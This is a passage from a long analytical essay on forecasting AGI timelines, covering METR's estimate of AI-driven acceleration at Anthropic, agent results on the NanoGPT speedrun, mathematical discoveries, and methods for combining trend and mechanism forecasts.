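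METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called that number very uncertain. By that estimate, if Anthropic now progresses at 2.0 times its old pace, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times that pace without AI. If the true pace is 1.3 times, it would be about 1.06 times without AI.

Some of the evidence about AI's share is weak. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, because people answered quickly and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

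Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code still means researchers are more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagree. In a simple model where output is the product of each kind of work raised to the power of its share of research, and coding's share is a third, eight times as much code only doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2.

The comparison with Anthropic's past could exaggerate the speed-up. METR says the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Part of that period also came before reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits with the acceleration on its own measures. If Anthropic's normal rate was a quarter higher than the measured one, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, but METR notes that it has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

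Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that they depended on the missing parts. It admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that its researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

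There are some reasons to trust it anyway. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. The researchers also did not simply confirm what they already believed. Mowshowitz says that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

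Anthropic's reason for the cuts also suggests that a leading laboratory can name improvements that outsiders cannot. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Some of the methods must therefore be clear enough to copy. But a method for faster research need not be the idea still missing for AGI. McCandlish also said METR itself had found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

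### What a faster search is worth

Doubling the pace of research makes a bigger difference if AGI needs more breakthroughs. The three landmarks between 2010 and 2024 imply an average of about 1.07 every five years. The table shows the chance of getting enough breakthroughs in five years if their pace rose by the factors in METR's range and stayed there throughout.

| Pace of breakthroughs | At least one | At least two | At least three |
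|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 29% | 9% |
| 1.3 times | 75% | 41% | 16% |
| 2 times | 88% | 63% | 36% |
| 3 times | 96% | 83% | 62% |

If the pace of breakthroughs doubles, someone who thinks AGI needs one breakthrough should raise their forecast from 66% to 88%, and someone who thinks it needs three should raise theirs fourfold, from 9% to 36%. Automated research is therefore the strongest reply to critics who think a great deal is missing, provided that it speeds up breakthroughs as much as test scores. METR measured only scores on well-defined tasks. If AI speeds up refinement but not discovery, the top row still applies.

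### Mathematics as a precedent

The strongest evidence that AI can make discoveries comes from mathematics. In April 2025 Patel remarked that language models had memorised almost every known fact without, as far as he knew, making a single discovery. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) cites the remark and counts three problems from famous lists that people had since solved with AI. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a question about equations built from polynomials, which Levent Alpöge and Claude disproved in three or more dimensions. Six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were still open in August 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that Claude and Alpöge have since proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

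An earlier attempt on the hypothesis shows that people may need to give AI little direction. According to Anthropic's account, which METR quoted in August, a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude got a result but not yet a proof. Still, the attempt fits the automation argument, because a person set the goal and the model chose the method. METR cautions that a plain prompt can hide the expertise people used to choose the problem, train the model and check the result.

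Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, uses mathematics as a guide to how AI research might progress. The company had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and solutions began to arrive one after another when it upgraded to a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76. He reasons that deep learning could change just as suddenly, because the field has a long history of simple insights that people missed for years. He writes that a similarly rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come "as soon as 2027".

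Pachocki presents this as a possibility ("conceivably") and gives no probability. Better pretraining might help a model learn a new job, or it might only improve its math while it still learns slowly.

In *Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math*, Patel told Sanderson, a mathematics presenter, that AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in any other field, so mathematics shows what is coming elsewhere. But his own earlier guess about mathematics was wrong. Three years before, he had asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold would be AGI. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right.

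AI research differs from mathematics mainly in how long it takes to find out whether an idea works. A computer can check a proof almost at once, but researchers have to test a new training method by experiment. Small trials can mislead because the most valuable methods are often those whose benefits grow with model size, and a full-size trial takes months and a large share of a company's chips.

Suppose a laboratory can afford 100 serious trials a year and one idea in 100 works, so it gets one success a year. An AI that proposes ten times as many ideas of the same quality does not change this, because the laboratory can still try only 100 of them. To get two successes, the AI has to choose ideas that work twice as often or make each trial half as expensive. In mathematics, where checking takes almost no resources, ten times as many ideas could yield ten times as many theorems.

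Some good ideas are hard to recognise even after they have been tried. Patel's episode *Terence Tao – Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery* recounts that Copernicus's model, with planets circling the sun, predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older earth-centred model, so a quick test would have rejected the better theory. Arvind Narayanan sees a similar limit in engineering. As Ajeya Cotra summarises his idea in their *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, systems such as self-driving cars improve by failing in real conditions, which takes time and needs people willing to be test subjects.

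### Agents in a training contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a small public test of how well AI does this kind of work. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time on eight graphics chips. METR (2026) classified all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

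Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR judged none of the four ideas deep. Two of them saved only about 1% each. Muon, a method one contestant invented for adjusting a model's parameters, saved 21%, and developers of large models later adopted it. The agents were still useful. One noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

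METR drew no strong conclusion from four cases, which looked much like recent human records. Nobody knows how many failed attempts came before them or how closely people directed the agents. METR noted more generally in July that reports of AI's contributions to such contests are skewed towards successes.

METR's data also partly support near-term forecasters. Ideas that contestants imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup, so invention accounts for only about a seventh of it on a logarithmic scale. An agent that applies known ideas well could therefore make much of the progress in a contest like this. But the contest started well behind the research frontier, and there are fewer existing ideas to borrow at the frontier.

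Newer models do much better. The AI company Prime Intellect let two agents work on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer, the starting values and a few settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents used about 10,000 runs over two weeks, and that the better one needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

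*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes the company's later, larger experiment with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the best human record by then was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. GPT-5.5 closed 8%, though in a much shorter run. No run produced a fundamentally new method.

The agents mostly found the same ideas, but the better ones ran better experiments. Weak models dropped an idea after a single noisy run, or after a crash caused by their own code. Fable tested pairs of changes that made training worse separately but helped together. A laboratory with a fixed number of trials needs this kind of judgement. The experiment therefore supports the claim that AI can speed up research, but gives little support to the claim that AI will find an idea nobody has had.

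METR's August review of discoveries found similar unevenness on a larger scale. Reported security flaws in OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and AI found at least 18 of them. Mathematics had sped up somewhat, but METR saw no clear acceleration in seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency, including the NanoGPT contest and the strength of the chess program Stockfish.

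Easy checking cannot be the whole explanation, because a computer can also score a chess program or a training run automatically. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on AI searches for security flaws, that some problems may suit language models better, or that companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. OpenAI has announced that work by its own model made generating text more than 15% more efficient. Improving a training method is more like improving an algorithm than proving a theorem, so the flat records count against the automation argument. But those records are public and date from before the autumn, so they are weak evidence about what happens inside the companies now.

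### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

Erdil's objection is that AI cannot speed up its own development for long without more computers and data. Economists have a simple way to put the question. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. An improvement that halves the computing power each system needs lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers. Yet the next improvement is harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

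2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months and *r* is 1.5, the next two take 4.8 and 3.8 months, and progress keeps speeding up. If *r* is 0.7, they take 8.1 and 10.9 months, and progress slows even though machines do all the work. Past data cannot settle the value of *r* easily, since they come from years when people did the research and the stock of chips was growing. METR's *Notes* include a July 2026 summary, by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, of a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

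The time spent waiting for experiments strengthens Erdil's case. If half the time needed for an advance goes to researchers' work and half to waiting for experiments, and AI shortens only the work, then making researchers 12 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or 1.85. That is close to METR's estimate and nearly the maximum, because even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace.

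The same doubling fits a more optimistic account, in which every doubling of productivity raises the pace by another 21%.

| Researchers' productivity | Pace if half the time is waiting | Pace if each doubling adds 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 1.85 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 6.9 |

The 12 comes from the staff polls that METR distrusted, so the table is only an illustration. But it shows that, even after a measured doubling, a forecaster needs evidence about bottlenecks to judge whether a further speed-up will follow. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic's stock of chips is still growing, and Erdil's objection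 will matter more if that growth slows.

Evidence from the other leading companies supports the automation argument less than Anthropic's does. Google DeepMind's index had risen steadily, and OpenAI attributed its pretraining gains mostly to long-term research and computing power. OpenAI saw meaningful design contributions from AI only in its newest models. OpenAI's 2026 acceleration, however steep, is therefore weak evidence for the automation argument and does not count as a second confirmation alongside METR's finding.

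Part of Erdil's slower path also concerns the economy more than AI. In Patel's 2025 interview with him and Besiroglu, one of the guests compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required new farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. Very intelligent AI would likewise be one of many things needed. This is a good reason to expect full automation, for which Erdil's median is 2040, to come well after AGI, but it gives little reason to doubt that AI could soon have the required abilities.

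### The revisions of November 2026

METR's assessment led several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, to change their forecasts within weeks. Paul Christiano, who had underestimated how soon AI would win Olympiad gold, went further. He now sees roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, according to Mowshowitz's account of his interview with Patel. Christiano attributed the change to AI's results on research tasks in mathematics and computer science and to the reports from METR and Anthropic.

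These forecasters all saw much the same evidence at the same time, so someone who has already accounted for METR's estimate and the autumn's proofs should not change their forecast again because two well-informed people changed theirs. Forecasters who all expect AI to automate AI research can also disagree by years about when. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI research will be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. A simple model that Kwa published in February, before the new evidence, put 99% automation at around 2032.

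Patel is the most useful case because he had named the obstacle that kept him from forecasting AGI sooner, which was continual learning. In February 2026 he was still asking Amodei why companies did not work on it, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, called him "remarkably obsessed with continual learning". By October, according to HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), he thought systems that match people in every cognitive domain were a couple of years away.

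Patel was still complaining of slow learning in November, so a remedy does not seem to explain his change of mind. He expected automated research to come first. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* quotes him as saying that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away". He expected AI to match the best experts in every field in 2030, several years after the earliest of those dates. He probably still thinks AGI needs continual learning and now expects automated researchers to find it. In the formula for a named obstacle, *q* stayed the same and *s* went up.

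This reasoning is circular if AI cannot do research well without continual learning, because the lack of it would slow the research meant to provide it. A human researcher gets better over months by learning which experiments tend to mislead, while a model with fixed parameters starts each project with the same judgement. Prime Intellect's agents are some evidence that research does not require this kind of learning, since they improved their results for days by keeping notes and repeating old tests. However, they were refining known ideas on a problem that a computer could score.

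Patel also reports that an Anthropic employee told him in October that AI would beat people at AI research within nine months, which means by July 2027. The employee cited inside information that they could not discuss. If agents still depend on people for the most important training ideas by then, the prediction was wrong, and forecasts that count on AI to find the missing breakthroughs should move to later dates.

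## How to weigh trends against mechanisms in one forecast

Nobody can check the Anthropic employee's prediction before July 2027, so anyone who needs a forecast now has to work with incomplete evidence. A single calculation can use both trends and mechanisms and show where two forecasters disagree.

### Three cases

Suppose that AGI needs either no breakthrough, one or three. If it needs none, scaling and refining present methods is enough. For the other two cases, the landmarks of 2010 to 2024 imply a 66% chance of at least one breakthrough within five years and a 9% chance of at least three. Everything else, such as larger training runs and fewer careless mistakes, also has to be ready in time. Suppose the chance of that is 70% in every case. If *w*₀, *w*₁ and *w*₃ are the probabilities that AGI needs none, one and three, the chance of AGI within five years is

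0.70 × (*w*₀ + 0.66 × *w*₁ + 0.09 × *w*₃).

The table applies this to two sets of weights, one for a typical near-term forecaster and one for a typical critic.

| Breakthroughs AGI needs | Chance of AGI within five years | Near-term forecaster's weight | Critic's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| One | 46% | 35% | 30% |
| Three | 6% | 25% | 60% |
| Overall forecast | | **46%** | **25%** |

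The two forecasters differ only in how many breakthroughs they think AGI still needs, and this puts their forecasts 21 points apart. The forecast depends less on whether AGI needs any breakthrough than on whether it needs several. Moving ten points of weight from "one breakthrough" to "none" raises the forecast by about two points, while moving ten from "three" to "none" raises it by about six.

The next table changes one input at a time.

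| Change | Near-term forecaster | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 46% | 25% |
| 50% chance that the rest is ready, instead of 70% | 33% | 18% |
| Breakthroughs arrive half as often | 38% | 16% |
| Breakthroughs arrive twice as often | 56% | 41% |
| Forecaster allows for the missing name | 44% | 20% |

The pace of discovery matters more to the critic, because 90% of the critic's weight is on futures that need a breakthrough.

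The last row uses Bayes' rule to account for the lack of a named breakthrough. The assumption is that a name is always missing when AGI needs no breakthrough. When AGI needs one or three breakthroughs, the assumed chance that a name is missing is 60% if they arrive within five years and 95% if they don't. The critic's own figures of 30% and 90% would lower the forecasts to 42% and 16%. With either set of figures, the missing name affects the forecasts less than the choice of weights does.

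### What research on forecasting adds

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. He found that the best forecasters tend to start from the outside view, the base rate in similar cases, and then adjust for the details. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner give the example of estimating whether a particular family has a pet. The reader learns about the family's jobs, ages and house, but the sensible starting point is the share of American households that have pets, about 62%.

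This advice is harder to follow for AGI, because people disagree about which cases are similar. Most of the tournament's questions also had answers within about a year. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead, which is as far as near-term AGI forecasts look. In a later tournament, superforecasters, the people with the best records on short-term questions, discussed threats to humanity, including AI, with specialists. Sarma and colleagues report that the two groups still disagreed substantially after months of discussion, and that nobody has evidence for how much weight to give either kind of expertise on AGI.

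Combining forecasts has a better record. In 1989 Robert Clemen reviewed some two hundred publications and found that averaging several forecasts usually improves accuracy, and that a simple average often does as well as cleverer weightings. Averages work because forecasts err in different directions. If *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

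√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

times that of a single forecast. For five forecasts with unrelated errors, this is 45%. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 92%, so averaging hardly helps.

Forecasts of AGI are probably closer to the second figure. Many rely on METR's chart, and many of the forecasters know one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the people most alarmed by AI a small world and names METR's report on Anthropic as the most influential new evidence behind their warnings. Averaging a trend forecast with a breakthrough count should therefore help more than averaging five trend forecasts. Someone who cannot choose between the near-term forecaster's weights and the critic's could reasonably average their 46% and 25% to get about 35%.

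The M-competitions, which Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982, test forecasting methods on data contestants have not seen. The first used 1,001 time series, mostly from business and economics. Simple extrapolation did about as well as complicated statistical methods, and averaging several methods was more accurate than using most of them alone. In the fourth, which covered 100,000 series, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of methods. Simple methods are not always the most accurate, since machine learning did best in the fifth, which used Walmart sales data.

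The first competition's data also support extending trends cautiously. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie showed that assuming growth would gradually fade improved forecasts, especially further ahead. If each year brings 90% of the previous year's growth, starting with the first year of the forecast, five years bring 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59 = 3.7 years' worth of growth at the old rate. Such a forecast would have done badly on METR's time horizon lately, because the horizon's growth sped up.

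These competitions tested forecasts of quantities that people measure repeatedly, so they are a fair guide to forecasting next year's test scores or chip spending. They are less suited to forecasting when AGI will arrive, and are a poor guide there, because it will arrive only once and there is no data series measuring how close it is.

### Who bears the burden of proof

People who disagree about AGI often argue about which side has to justify itself. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a long written debate from 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen challenged Abram Demski, another researcher concerned with AI risk. Demski gave about a 50% chance that by 2029 there would be AI that is generally intelligent and rapidly improves itself, which is more demanding than AGI alone.

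Benson-Tilsen argued that general intelligence probably needs several ideas about algorithms. Nobody has strong evidence that researchers already have most of them, so forecasters should admit that they know little and spread their probability over many years. He compared trend extrapolation to watching the number of horses that pull a carriage double from one to eight, then predicting a horse-drawn carriage that can pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented engines.

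Demski answered that an AI company can fail at one approach and try another as often as it likes. He said companies had already changed course twice when returns diminished, turning to human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. He also expected AI that merely found and combined existing ideas to speed up research a great deal. Benson-Tilsen agreed that there would be some speed-up but doubted it would be much more than twofold for the research that matters. He thought most researchers never have the kind of idea such research needs, and that a lucky one has it once in a lifetime.

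Demski then worked out what his own forecast required. New training methods of that size had arrived about every two years, so only one or two more would come before the date he had in mind. Either those would have to be enough, or scaling would have to be enough before the money ran out around 2028. He doubted that scaling alone would do it and lowered his 50% to about 30%. Counting the steps changed his mind, which arguing over the trend had not done. The drop is weak evidence that 30% is right, though, because Demski admitted that his dates depend heavily on whom he has talked to recently. His dates are decades away after he talks to Benson-Tilsen and a few years away after he talks to Kokotajlo.

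In another exchange, a defender of short forecasts told Benson-Tilsen that predicting in 1995 that Moore's law would continue was a confident claim, but that predicting it would stop needed more justification. Benson-Tilsen replied that Moore's law does have an end, which physicists can roughly predict from the size of atoms. He then described someone who once put 80% on AGI being more than fifteen years away and, five years later, put 50% on it arriving within ten. That person must have ruled out at least three-quarters of the late scenarios, and Benson-Tilsen asked which observations had ruled them out.

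This person needs evidence that is about four times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far off. Progress since 2020 could plausibly be that evidence. Benson-Tilsen replies that language models do impressive things with less general intelligence than people had assumed those things required, so each success is weaker evidence than it seems.

A base rate helps show how much evidence each forecast needs. Davidson's 8% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, spread evenly, is about 2.5% in any five years. Raising that to the near-term forecaster's 46% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 33, and even the critic's 25% takes a ratio of 13. The near-term forecaster has more to justify, but both need strong evidence.

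Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance still needs a mechanism, even though 5% is close to that starting point, because they have to explain why six years of rapid progress, including proofs of famous conjectures, should count for almost nothing. In the three-case calculation, even someone certain that AGI needs three breakthroughs gets 6%. A forecast of 5% or less therefore requires more than three missing breakthroughs, a much slower pace of discovery, or serious delays elsewhere, and each of these is a claim about causes. Benson-Tilsen makes such a claim, arguing that the necessary ideas are rare and that the leading companies are not working on them.

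Other confident forecasts of late AGI have relied on evidence that is now out of date. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cited near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. Sarma and colleagues report that Google's best system had scored about 85% by February 2026. It is unclear how much of the gain reflects general reasoning, and the forecast may still prove right, but it now needs other evidence.

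*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued that faster programming brings AGI sooner only if current research is already on the path to it. A commenter replied that this kind of research had produced, within about five years, machines that talk and write programs, so people who expect that progress to stop should say why. Its author named two things that would change their mind, new insights from AI and METR's results holding up, and added in 2026, "It looks like I was wrong!"

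A forecaster who doesn't know which case is right can weight them all equally, but the forecast still depends on which cases are listed. Equal weights on the three cases give a 41% chance of AGI within five years. Adding a fourth case, in which AGI needs ten breakthroughs, lowers the equally weighted chance to 31%.

### A model that joins trend and cause

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, combines the two approaches in more detail. The forecaster extends METR's trend and guesses the time horizon at which AI could do all of a company's coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder. The model converts that time horizon into the effective compute required, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

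It then estimates when a leading company will have that much, using separate forecasts for chips, staff and AI's own contribution to research. The date moves later if chip supply slows and earlier if AI speeds up research. From that point, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI matches the best human researchers. Running the model many times with different inputs produces a spread of dates.

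The causal part does not remove the uncertainty in the trend. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives in 2029 if the time horizon grows faster than exponentially and in 2034 if growth is exponential. Exponential growth with the faster doubling time of recent years gives 2030. METR's data do not clearly show which is right.

The model has no separate entry for an unnamed breakthrough. Kokotajlo wondered whether to give new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope of the trend, which would resemble the three-case calculation. Instead, the forecasters used their judgement to adjust the model's output. Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data, and put a 10% chance on dates after 2085.

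Such allowances are sensible because past corrections have been large. The December 2025 version put fully automated coding three to five years later than the previous version. The earlier model had ignored that improvements get harder to find, and part of it contained a bug. These corrections changed the forecasters' views more than the year's new evidence did.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that relying on the time horizon had "huge weaknesses", since there might be no finite horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how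 much AI speeds up programmers.

The extrapolation for uplift uses the speed-up minus one, so no speed-up counts as zero. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the figure is 0.5, and three doublings bring it to 4, which means programmers work five times as fast. Uplift is closer to what the forecast is about than a test score is, but companies rarely publish reliable measurements of it.

### How far outsiders can check such models

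Sarma and colleagues write that no AGI forecast has yet come due, so nobody can measure how accurate any method is. They single out two influential models, neither of which independent researchers have systematically reproduced or tried to break. Ajeya Cotra based hers on the computing power of the human brain, and Davidson simulated AI speeding up its own development. Cotra's 2020 model gave a median of about 2050, and Davidson's gave 2040. Both models were built on causes, but they underestimated how fast computing power and algorithms would improve, and updating them for the faster growth since then moves both dates to around 2030.

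The review rates each kind of evidence by how consistent and independent it is. Trends in computing power and investment rate high, as does the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. Scaling laws rate medium, and specific dates rate low. Investment is less independent than its high rating suggests, as the review notes, because the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions. The review's wording also calls for some caution, because language models drafted most of it before the researchers checked it.

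As a remedy, Sarma and colleagues propose deliberately attacking the models' assumptions and comparing their intermediate predictions with events. Kokotajlo made this easier in December 2025 by saying what would change his mind. He thought METR's trend would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He also said AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would point to earlier dates, while twofold or less would point to later ones. Outsiders can check predictions like these long before anyone knows when AGI will arrive.

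### When to rely on each

The record of other technologies and the AI data support a few working rules.

| | Rely on the trend | Rely on the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the forecast | The measured quantity, such as a test score | Something the measure may miss, such as learning a job |
| Distance ahead | A few years, and less than the trend has lasted | Longer |
| Sources of progress | Several that can replace one another | One, or a temporary boost |
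| Money, chips and power | Can keep growing until the date | Likely to run short before it |
| Main obstacle | Shrinks as the trend rises | Stays while the trend rises |

When the rows conflict, the forecast's target should count most. A forecaster can use the trend to predict AI's test scores in 2028 but needs a mechanism to judge whether a system with those scores is AGI. In the three-case calculation, trends are the best evidence for the 70%, while obstacles and the record of breakthroughs are the best evidence for the weights and arrival chances.

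Under these rules, a forecast can also fall while its trend holds. Suppose that at the end of 2028 test scores are exactly on trend, but AI still cannot learn an unfamiliar job from a colleague. A forecaster might think this outcome 30% likely if AGI needs no breakthrough, 70% likely if it needs one and 90% likely if it needs three. The near-term forecaster's weights on these three cases then become 20%, 42% and 38%, and the chance of AGI in the following five years is 36% instead of 46%.

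### Acting before the dispute ends

Many decisions do not depend on the exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if AGI arrives within five years. It is worth buying if the chance is above 2%, so someone who gives 10% and someone who gives 40% should both buy it. If it would prevent only $3 million of damage, the threshold is 33%, and the choice depends on which of them weighted trends and mechanisms correctly.

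Sarma and colleagues similarly favour spending now on people who can test advanced AI and on ways to track its progress, because both are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. By contrast, strict near-term rules make sense only if AGI is close, and they can burden small companies and slow useful research. They also warn that people can use the threat of a catastrophe to justify almost any expense if nobody counts the costs.

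Waiting for the forecasters to agree is also risky. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He called a plan bad if it needs more time than that, and equally bad if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.
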